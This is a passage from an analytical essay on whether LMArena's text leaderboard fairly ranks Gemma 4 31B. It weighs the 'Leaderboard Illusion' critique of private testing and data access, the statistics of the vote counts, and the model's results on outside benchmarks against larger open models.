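*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of the leaderboard. It combines records of about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they acknowledge this.

To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and recorded identifying information from the anonymous models' responses. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Most of Google's 10 were versions of Gemini, its closed model, and one was a version of Gemma 3.

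The best of several measured scores is likely to be a lucky one. If N versions have measured scores s₁ to s_N, all drawn from the same distribution, then for any single version k:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k], whenever N is at least 2

The Bradley-Terry model treats the published score as an ordinary measurement and does not correct for this selection.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose versions scatter around a true score of 1200. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but their main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena replied that the result depends on the spread the simulation used, which it said Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that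 the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

LMArena's figure is about what luck alone would produce. A model with 3,000 votes has an interval of roughly ±11 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 5.6 points. The best of 50 equally strong versions should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 13 points, too high. The larger figures from Singh and colleagues also include real differences in how much the versions please voters.

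LMArena sees no harm in that part of the gain, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that developers often finish with several candidates of similar quality, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on the Arena can lead them to choose the one its voters prefer. Both can be right, since the published score may correctly measure how much voters like the chosen version while exaggerating the general quality of the developer's work.

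Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the intervals overlap, and with an uncertainty of about ±20 on each score, a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But that noise also makes a second attempt worthwhile, because it may score higher by chance. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than their combined uncertainty.

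LMArena replied to the fairness criticism that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. But Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

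Arena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the unpublished scores. If a company can test dozens of versions and publish only one score, it benefits from doing so. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to cap private versions, for example at three per developer. LMArena agreed to neither in its reply. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The "preliminary" tag followed in September 2025.

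Google's launch material for Gemma 4 gives scores for the released models but not the number of versions it tested. That is no evidence of misconduct, since Arena's rules allow such tests, but we can estimate how much they could have mattered. Suppose Google tested several equally strong versions of the 31B and each received 4,500 votes, about as many as the released model had at launch:

| Versions tested | Average gain from luck at launch | Gain remaining in November |
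|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | about 4 points | about 3 points |
| 10 | about 7 points | about 5 points |

The last column assumes that Arena kept the early votes and added about 1,600 new ones. The 31B led Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B by one point at launch, so a gain of this size could have decided whether it ranked third, fourth or fifth. The same gain could explain little of the 31B's 47-point lead over Qwen 3.5 27B, the dense model of similar size.

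### Access to votes and training on them

A developer whose models appear often on the Arena sees more of its visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

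Developers that serve their own models receive every prompt sent to those models. When another company hosts a model, the model's developer often has only public data, or has to ask Arena for 20% of the battles involving that model.

LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use, and that the largest laboratories tend to have several of them. It also rejected the claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data and put the figure at 40.9%. The difference comes mostly from how each side defines "open". Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models with open weights, such as Llama and Gemma. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

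Gemma 4 31B is unusual because it is an open model from one of the companies with the most Arena data. Google could have learned a lot from Gemini's battles, but the 31B itself received few votes. LMArena's preference for the best models does not explain the low count, because Kimi K2.5 Thinking ranked slightly below the 31B in November and had 12 times as many votes.

To test how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o choosing between the copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

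| Share of Arena data in training | Preferred to Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the training had fitted the model to the Arena without making it better in general. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by an AI rather than human voters, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the Arena.

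LMArena is right about the number, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model answer Arena-style questions, because Singh and colleagues kept the rest of the training the same. The improvement may be real, however. Arena prompts are questions that people actually asked, and a model trained on them may have learned to answer such questions better. A multiple-choice test would not detect that.

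Memorising past prompts would help a model only a little. In a set of almost 200,000 prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Arena also reduces the number of very common prompts before it calculates scores, which should make the advantage smaller still.

It is not established whether Google trained Gemma 4 on Arena prompts. NVIDIA's page for the 31B describes the training data only in general terms. It says the data has a cut-off date of January 2025, covers more than 140 languages, and was filtered for quality and safety. The lack of detail is not evidence that Google used Arena prompts.

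### Tuning a model to please voters

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the usual example of a model tuned for the Arena. In early April 2025 it rose to second place, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

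Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. By November 2026 it had fallen to 260th out of 427, mostly because many better models had been released since. Still, the episode showed that a developer could reach the top of the Arena with a model that the public did not have.

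The 31B doesn't fit this pattern because its score held steady after release. If the released version had been 50 points worse than the one Arena tested, the later votes, though few, would have lowered its score by about 13 points. A smaller difference could have gone unnoticed.

A developer can also tune the released model itself, in which case nothing would change after launch. Style control removes the estimated effect of length and formatting but does not adjust for a friendly tone or confidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model handles long and consequential tasks. Its argument rests on the findings of Singh and colleagues, who mainly studied private testing and access to data and did not measure what persuades voters.

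The leaderboard itself offers better evidence that everyday votes depend on something besides reasoning. On 22 November 2026, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o was 101st overall, ahead of GPT-5 (High) at 113th, although only GPT-5 reasons before it answers. In Arena's ranking for mathematics prompts, GPT-5 (High) was 109th and ChatGPT-4o was 167th. GPT-4.5, another model without a thinking mode, was 96th overall but 160th in mathematics.

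The 31B rose from 84th to 64th in mathematics. We would expect it to have fallen, as those two models did, if its rank came mainly from a pleasant manner. The smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B rose even more, from 107th to 61st.

Voters also reward some abilities that many tests overlook, such as skill in languages other than English. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in those languages grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If Gemma 4 is better than its rivals in those languages, as some Reddit users thought, it would deservedly have an advantage in a large share of the votes.

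### How few votes decide the order

Even honest votes for an unaltered model can leave close rivals in the wrong order. We can estimate how many votes would have changed Gemma 4's third place from the formula that turns a score gap into a chance of winning. For evenly matched models, one point changes that chance by:

(ln 10 / 400) × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00144

With about 4,500 votes, one point corresponds to 4,500 × 0.00144 ≈ 6.5 votes. At launch the 31B was one point ahead of Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, so it would have lost third place if about seven of the votes for it had switched to its opponents. It was 5 points behind GLM-5 and would have drawn level if about 32 votes, or 0.7% of the total, had switched to it. These estimates simplify the real calculation by assuming that the 31B met opponents of its own strength and that their scores stayed fixed.

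Because so few votes can decide the order of close rivals, careless or dishonest voters could easily affect it. Arena has used a filter for anomalous voters since September 2025 to address this problem. In January 2026 it also began applying its filters more consistently across all its votes. It reported minimal changes in rank but warned that models with few votes might see larger swings. Both changes came before Gemma 4's launch, so they have applied to its score from the start. Filtering cannot remove ordinary chance, though, which is enough on its own to reorder models one point apart.

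Voters also often see no difference between the two answers. The 31B had 6,130 votes in mid-November, but only 4,219 remain in the Arena table that leaves out ties, so voters did not pick a winner in 31% of its battles. Without ties, GLM-5 scores 1461 ± 6, the 31B scores 1455 ± 11 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking scores 1450 ± 4. The order is the same as with ties, and the gaps are still within the margin of error.

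### A changing mixture of questions

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same. Singh and colleagues simulated what can happen when they change. The simulation had four models and two kinds of task, and one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early battles mostly used the first task and later ones the second. When one model dropped out halfway, the final ranking of all four changed because that model's score still reflected the old mixture of tasks.

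"The Leaderboard Illusion" treats this as a real danger because Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. It had dropped 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of closed ones. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

Arena has not retired Gemma 4 31B, but the model has received so few new votes that the same problem could apply. In May, Arena began counting votes from direct chats converted into battles, which shifted the mix towards harder prompts and coding. Arena does not count ties in these battles.

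That gives a rough way to see which models have many such votes. Ties make up 31% of the votes for the 31B and 30% for Gemma 3 27B, which dates from 2025, but only 26% for GLM 5.3, which joined in August 2026. The 31B therefore resembles the older model. This is only a hint, because stronger models may also tie less often, but it fits the estimate that about three quarters of the 31B's votes date from around its launch.

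These votes are biased towards the left-hand answer and towards models from the same company as the earlier one. Arena corrects for both biases by adding a term for each to the regression, as it does for style. The same-company correction matters for Google, whose many Gemini models could otherwise have given Gemma an advantage. Neither term adjusts for the harder mix of questions, so if the 31B does worse than its rivals in long conversations or on code, its mostly older votes make it look slightly too good.

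### Gemma 4's standing by category

Harder questions are a useful check because voters who know the subject should find it easier to spot an appealing but wrong answer. Arena sorts prompts into categories and ranks the models within each, still using human votes. For the hard-prompts category, Arena says a language model labels each prompt against seven criteria, such as specificity, but does not judge the answers.

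These were the ranks on 22 November 2026, with those for difficult questions from Arena's hard-prompts board:

| Category | Share of all votes | GLM-5 | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-4.7 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Kimi K2.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100% | 73rd | 84th | 104th | 107th | 121st |
| Hard prompts | 48% | 76th | 81st | 101st | 102nd | 106th |
| Mathematics | 8% | 96th | 64th | 120th | 61st | 102nd |

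Kimi K2.5 Instant is the version that answers without thinking first, so it is not the one that ranked second at Gemma 4's launch.

The gap between the 31B and GLM-5 shrinks from 11 places overall to 5 on hard prompts, and in mathematics the 31B is 32 places ahead. These differences are less certain than they look. If the 31B's votes are spread across categories in the same proportions as other models' votes, it has about 3,000 votes on hard prompts and 480 in mathematics, with intervals of roughly ±10 and ±25 points. Around the 31B's place on the overall board, 32 places cover only about 17 points. The mathematics ranking does not prove that the 31B is better than GLM-5, but it is evidence against the idea that the 31B falls behind on harder questions. Pure luck is less likely because both Gemma models rose so far.

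Coding is less favourable to Gemma. Arena's coding scores for 14 May 2026, in a list of the best models for their price, put the 31B behind most of the large open models shown:

| Open model | Coding score, 14 May 2026 | Lead over Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1527 | +29 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1519 | +21 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1517 | +19 |
| Kimi K2.5 Instant | 1506 | +8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) | 1500 | +2 |
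| Gemma 4 31B | 1498 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (thinking) | 1486 | −12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1390 | −108 |

A 29-point lead means voters would prefer GLM-5.1 on coding questions about 54% of the time. GLM-5.1's lead across all prompts was already 24 points in June, so coding adds little. Kimi K2.6's 21-point lead is better evidence of an advantage in coding specifically, because its overall lead in June was within the margin of error.

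The clearest difference is with Kimi K2.5 Instant, which scored about 21 points below the 31B across all prompts in November but 8 points above it on coding in May. The dates differ, and Arena's list gives no confidence intervals. If coding accounted for a quarter of the 31B's votes, its coding score would be uncertain by about 16 points, so the 8-point gap alone could be due to chance. The swing of nearly 30 points is harder to explain by chance, and it suggests that the 31B is weaker at coding than its overall score implies, at least compared with Moonshot's models.

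The coding votes also suggest that Arena voters reward more than charm. When they asked about code, the 31B led the much larger gpt-oss-120b by 108 points, compared with 97 on Google's launch chart.

The Expert leaderboard, which Arena introduced in November 2025, should be a stricter test. It uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require, while the older Arena Hard selection included about a third. If 5.5% of Gemma 4 31B's votes came from Expert prompts, it would have about 340 Expert votes and an interval of about ±30, too wide to distinguish it from nearly all the open models ranked near it.

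Comparing scores with and without style control would show how much the 31B gains from long or heavily formatted answers. Google's launch chart doesn't allow this comparison because it gives only one score for each model.

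## Do other tests agree with the ranking?

Other tests agree in part. On short exam questions with one right answer, Gemma 4 31B scores within a few points of the large models ranked near it on the Arena at launch. On very hard factual questions and long tasks with tools, it usually scores well below them. Google has not published this comparison, so the figures come from several companies' reports. Some of the gaps are too small to trust.

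### Google's own results

Google DeepMind tested the 31B with thinking switched on. The scores below are percentages, except for Codeforces.

| Test | Task | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions in many academic subjects | 85.2 | 67.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions that are hard to look up | 84.3 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2026 | Problems from an American school mathematics competition | 89.2 | 20.8 |
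| LiveCodeBench v6 | Recent programming-contest problems | 80.0 | 29.1 |
| Codeforces | Rating on a programming-contest site | 2150 | 110 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions written by specialists to be as hard as possible | 19.5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam with search | The same, with a search tool | 26.5 | – |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Multi-step jobs on a computer's command line | 36.0 | 4.0 |
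| Tau2, airline | Customer service with tools and company rules | 75.0 | 39.0 |
| Tau2, retail | The same, for a shop | 86.4 | 6.6 |
| Tau2, telecom | The same, for a phone company | 69.3 | 3.1 |
| MRCR v2 at 128k | Finding one of eight similar passages in about 128,000 tokens of text | 66.4 | 13.5 |

The gain over Gemma 3 comes partly from the thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacks. Google DeepMind's model card labels Gemma 3's scores "no think". Writing pages of working before answering helps a lot in competition mathematics, so the jump from 20.8 to 89.2 on AIME overstates how much the underlying model improved.

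Thinking explains only part of the gap. Google DeepMind also ran several tests on long texts without either model thinking, and the 31B was still far ahead of Gemma 3. On RULER, which hides pieces of information in a long text, the 31B scored 96.4 at 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 scored 66.0. On GraphWalks, where the model has to follow links through a network described in the text, the 31B scored 82.3 and Gemma 3 scored 32.8. In another test, the model has to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using half of a grammar book. The 31B scored 52.9 and Gemma 3 scored 41.0. The technical report has no scores without thinking for mathematics or science, so the size of thinking's effect on those subjects is unknown.

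Two models could be close on the Arena and still differ a good deal on hard tasks. Voters preferred the 31B to Gemma 3 only about 62% of the time, although the 31B solved nearly nine in ten AIME problems and Gemma 3 solved about two in ten. Most visitors do not ask competition problems, and on an easy question a much weaker model can give an equally good answer.

### A comparison with the larger models

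Google DeepMind's benchmark tables contain only Gemma models, but the makers of the larger models published scores on many of the same tests. The table below combines Google DeepMind's figures with those in Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and Alibaba Cloud's launch post for the large Qwen model, *Qwen3.5*.

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B |
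|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 85.2 | – | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | – | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.0 | – | 48.7 | – |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76.0 | – | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 98.9 | – | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 88.4 | – | 86.0 | 88.5 |
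| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 28.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 26.5 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Tau2, average | 76.9 | 89.7 | 80.2 | 86.7 |

These scores come from each model's developer, except for some of Kimi K2.5's. Z.ai measured Kimi K2.5's scores on AIME and Tau2, and Alibaba published the model's scores on IFBench, IFEval and MMMLU.

Scores from different companies are not strictly comparable, because two companies can get different results for the same model. Artificial Analysis measured the 31B at 86% on GPQA Diamond and 23% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Google reported 84.3% and 19.5%. Z.ai put Kimi K2.5 at 80.2 on Tau2, and Alibaba put it at 77.0. A gap of two or three points between columns could therefore come from the settings alone.

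Some differences in settings are known. On Tau2, Z.ai changed the prompt slightly in the retail and telecom parts to stop the simulated customer from ending the conversation too early, while Alibaba kept the official set-up for those parts. Both companies corrected faults in the airline part, and Google does not say whether it did. Token limits also differed. Z.ai let GLM-5 write up to 131,072 tokens on most reasoning tests. Moonshot set a limit of 96,000 for Kimi K2.5 on GPQA, according to a copy of its notes hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers. Google DeepMind gives no limit for Gemma.

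The exams are also short. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the choice of questions gives the 31B's score a 95% margin of about ±5 points. The 31B trails the three larger models by three to eight questions. On AIME, Z.ai used only the first of the year's two papers, which has 15 problems, so the 3.5-point gap between GLM-5 and the 31B is about half a problem.

Still, the 31B is behind in all eleven comparisons in the first five rows. Chance and settings would be unlikely to favour the larger models every time, so those models are probably slightly better at science, mathematics and programming problems. The Arena ranked the 31B above GLM-5 in mathematics, but on a small number of votes, and the AIME results don't support that lead.

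The 31B does best at following instructions and answering in languages other than English. On IFBench, which tests whether answers meet precise requirements of form, it beats Kimi K2.5 by almost 6 points and is level with the large Qwen model. It beats both models on IFEval, an older test of the same kind, but the companies may have used different scoring methods, some stricter than others. On the multilingual test MMMLU, it is 2.4 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 and level with Qwen.

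Arena visitors would notice these skills in one or two messages. Some Reddit users suggest that multilingual skill helps Gemma on the Arena. The scores fit that suggestion when the 31B is compared with Kimi K2.5, but the 31B has no advantage over the large Qwen model on this test.

Google's figures for SciCode, IFBench and Terminal Bench Hard are whole numbers and match those from Artificial Analysis exactly. Google may have taken them from there, in which case the two sources count as one measurement.

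Image tests follow a similar pattern, although the text leaderboard doesn't include images. On MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the 31B scored 85.6, between Kimi K2.5 at 84.2 and the large Qwen model at 88.6. On MedXpertQA, which requires specialist medical knowledge, the 31B scored 61.3, while Alibaba reported 65.3 for Kimi K2.5 and 70.0 for Qwen.

### Hard factual knowledge

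The 31B is only about 2 points behind on MMLU Pro, whose questions mostly cover textbook material. On Humanity's Last Exam it is 9 to 11 points behind, and its score is about two thirds of theirs.

Differences in how the test was run can explain little of this. Z.ai used only the questions without images, while Moonshot used the full set. Kimi K2.5 scored 31.5 on the text questions and 30.1 on the full set, so the choice changed its score by only about 1.4 points. If we use Artificial Analysis's 23% for the 31B instead of Google's 19.5%, the gap to GLM-5 falls to 7.5 points, which is still large for a test with about 2,500 questions. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen 3.5 27B 22%, so the two small models are about equal on this test.

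AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, focuses more on factual knowledge than Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes knowledge with reasoning. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines to answer, then scales the total to between −100 and 100. The 31B scored −45, so its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 45 for every 100 questions. Qwen 3.5 27B scored −42, and DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, scored −21.

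This score depends on caution as well as knowledge. A model that answered every question and got 27.5% right would score −45. A model that got 15% right, got 35% wrong and declined the other half would score −20, despite having less knowledge. Declining more often probably explains why Gemma 4 E4B, the version for phones, scored −20, much better than the 31B, since a model several times smaller is unlikely to have more factual knowledge.

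The result is therefore better evidence that the 31B guesses too often than that it knows little. Google DeepMind says it tried to reduce invented answers by including training examples that encourage hedging and refusals, but the 31B still guessed on this test.

SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, would allow a more direct comparison, but Google DeepMind's tables have no score for the 31B. Even very large open models score low on it, so a large number of parameters evidently does not guarantee good recall of facts. Moonshot reports 36.9 for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and 27.5 for DeepSeek V3.2, against 72.1 for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro.

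### Long tasks with tools

Giving a model tools should help it with questions it cannot answer from memory. On Humanity's Last Exam, the three larger models each gained about 20 points from tools, while the 31B gained 7:

- GLM-5: 30.5 to 50.4, a gain of 19.9
- Kimi K2.5: 30.1 to 50.2, a gain of 20.1
- Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B: 28.7 to 48.3, a gain of 19.6
- Gemma 4 31B: 19.5 to 26.5, a gain of 7.0

The tools may explain part of the difference. Google mentions only search, whereas the others mention "tools", which can include running code and opening web pages. Alibaba also removes old search results from the model's text when they take up too much room, so the model can keep searching. Google does not describe anything similar. But the larger models gained almost equally under three companies' set-ups, so the set-up is unlikely to account for the whole shortfall.

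On Tau2, the 31B is close to Kimi K2.5 and well behind the other two. The 31B and Kimi K2.5 are level if we use Alibaba's figure of 77.0 for Kimi K2.5. The 31B's average covers a wide range of scores, from 86.4 in retail to 69.3 in telecom. The smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B does almost as well in retail, at 85.5, but scores only 43.0 in telecom.

The 31B falls furthest behind in software engineering. Alibaba tested it alongside its own models when it released Qwen 3.6 27B in April 2026, and the results appear on the Qwen model's Hugging Face download page, *Qwen3.6 27B*. The SkillsBench figures below come from a copy of the same table by Mirai, which published a compressed version of the Qwen model.

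| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.0 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.7 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 51.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.9 | 41.6 | 52.5 |
| SkillsBench | 23.6 | 27.2 | 30.0 |

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The large Qwen model solved 121 more tasks than Gemma 4 31B, which is far too big a difference to be chance. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 77.8% and 76.8% in their developers' own tests.

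Alibaba competes with Google and had some influence over this result. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, it ran the SWE-bench tests in its own agent software, which lets the model type commands and edit files. If Alibaba also trained its models in similar software, Gemma was at a disadvantage. Alibaba may not have run every test in the comparison itself. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* lists Alibaba's GPQA and AIME figures for the 31B, which exactly match Google's. Google published no SWE-bench scores, so Alibaba presumably produced those.

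Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a fairer comparison. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes its tasks as complete command-line jobs. Alibaba used publicly available agent software, gave each task up to three hours and averaged five runs. Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher than Qwen 3.5 27B, and Artificial Analysis also found Gemma ahead on Terminal Bench Hard, by 36% to 33%. Gemma trails the same Qwen model by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the agent software or training for that kind of task matters a great deal.

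The larger models stay ahead even on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The big Qwen model leads the 31B by 9.6 points, or eight to nine of the 89 tasks. Z.ai lists GLM-5 at 56.2 and Kimi K2.5 at 50.8 with the same agent software, 13 and 8 points above Alibaba's figure for Gemma. With so few tasks, the exact size of each lead is uncertain, but all three models score higher than Gemma.

Another reason to discount SWE-bench Verified is that it has been public for more than two years, so developers have had time to train for it. SWE-rebench uses newly collected problems, and on its January 2026 edition GLM-5 solved 42.1% and Kimi K2.5 37.9%, about half their scores on the older test. The new problems may be harder, but a lead on the old test may still shrink on unseen problems. Z.ai's comparison has no SWE-rebench score for the 31B.

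Arena has a separate leaderboard for programming, Code Arena. Z.ai reported in February 2026 that GLM-5 was the top open model on both Code Arena and the text leaderboard. Google DeepMind's technical report gives Gemma's place only on the text leaderboard.

### An index from outside

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index avoids most of the problems with comparing developers' figures. In April 2026 it combined ten tests, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, IFBench, SciCode, Terminal-Bench Hard, AA-Omniscience, the telecom part of Tau2, and GDPval-AA, which covers realistic office work.

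Z.ai quotes a score of 50 for GLM-5 on version 4.0 of the index. GLM-4.7 has 42 points both there and in Artificial Analysis's April comparison, so the scales appear to be the same. That allows us to put the index next to the Arena for the top six open models at Gemma's launch:

| Model | Arena score at launch | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1456 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1455 | 47 |
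| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | 39 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 1450 | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 | between 1442 and 1450 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1442 | 31 |

Both columns put the other five models in the same order, but the 31B drops from third to fifth. Among all open models, it ranked eighth at best on the index, since Qwen 3.5 27B, DeepSeek V3.2 and another Chinese company's MiniMax-M2.5 also scored 42.

The 31B's Arena score is higher than its index score would suggest. Gemma 3 27B scored 10 on the index, 29 points below the 31B, and was about 85 points below it on the Arena, or about 3 Arena points for each index point. GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 are 8 points apart on the index and were 16 apart on the Arena in November, or 2 for each index point. At these rates, the 11 index points between the 31B and GLM-5 would correspond to an Arena gap of roughly 22 to 32 points. The actual gap was 5 points both at launch and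 in November, when the uncertainty was 8 points.

This estimate assumes a fixed conversion between two quite different scales, so it shouldn't be taken as a correction to the Arena score. It does suggest the disagreement is larger than the margin of error in the votes.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from a few of the ten tests. Apart from the agentic tests, the 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B had similar results:

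| Test by Artificial Analysis | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 86% | 86% |
| IFBench | 76% | 76% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23% | 22% |
| SciCode | 43% | 40% |
| TerminalBench Hard | 36% | 33% |

Artificial Analysis counts TerminalBench Hard as a coding test, which leaves GDPval-AA and the telecom part of Tau2 as its agentic tests. The 31B must have fallen behind its rivals mostly on those two. Telecom was also the weakest of its three Tau2 results in Google's own tests. With retail in place of telecom, the 31B might have scored closer to its rivals.

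The 31B may have scored lower partly because it wrote less, since a model that thinks for longer usually does better on hard problems. Like Qwen 3.5 27B and GLM-4.7, the other two models with 42 points used more tokens than the 31B's 39 million. MiniMax-M2.5 used 56 million and DeepSeek V3.2 used 61 million. Artificial Analysis did not test whether more thinking would have raised the 31B's score.

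Artificial Analysis has since replaced all the tests in the index with much harder ones. Many of these involve long agentic work, such as fixing open-source software, automating office programs and doing scientific research through a command line. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*, the model scored 4 points in late November 2026, while the median for open models with between 4 and 40 billion parameters was 10. The drop from 39 is due to the harder tests and does not mean that the model got worse.

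A score of 4 is so near the bottom of the scale that it is little help in comparing the 31B with GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5, which could also have fallen a long way. It is more useful to compare the 31B with models of its own size. In April Artificial Analysis counted it among the best of them, but seven months later it was below the median. On the Arena it was still in the top fifth of all models in late November. The Arena's list includes many old models, which makes a high place easier to keep, and visitors' questions have not become harder in the way the index has.

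### A test in materials science

Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) compared the 31B with larger models under identical conditions, on a task that developers are unlikely to have prepared for. Their paper, *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, tests whether language models can guide a search for new materials. They gave each model a list of candidate materials and asked it to pick the most promising one. The model then learned that candidate's measured value and picked again, until it found the best material on the list. They repeated each search from 25 starting points.

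The table gives the average number of picks needed, so lower is better. The last column is for a standard statistical method that doesn't use a language model.

| Property to maximise | Candidates | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (a magnetic effect on light) | 921 | 31 | 27 | 23 | 111 | 8 |
| Coercivity (resistance to demagnetisation) | 921 | 210 | 195 | 258 | 236 | 92 |
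| Strength of steel | 312 | 44 | 48 | 53 | 88 | 43 |
| Electrostrain (stretching in an electric field) | 81 | 14 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 18 |

Demir and colleagues ranked the 31B among the strongest language models on all four tasks. It needed fewer picks than the large Qwen model on three of them, but results varied so much between starting points that all four differences could be due to chance. Three of the large Qwen model's four results also come from substitute runs, because the full ones were too expensive. The 31B clearly beat DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on Kerr rotation and steel.

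Part of that lead comes from how the researchers presented the list. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly chose candidates near the top and, in the steel search, almost never chose any past the first 100. When the researchers showed the models 20 candidates at a time and let the winners compete, the average number of picks DeepSeek needed on steel fell from 88 to 33, while the 31B's rose from 44 to 78. The 31B also got much worse on coercivity, where it needed 390 picks and the large Qwen model needed 179.

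The study suggests that the 31B can compete with larger models when each step is a self-contained judgement. It doesn't show that Gemma is unusual in this, because Qwen 3.5 27B did about as well with the full list. Demir and colleagues found that larger models had no consistent advantage, and on three of the four tasks the statistical method beat every language model given the full list.

### How much an Arena tie should predict

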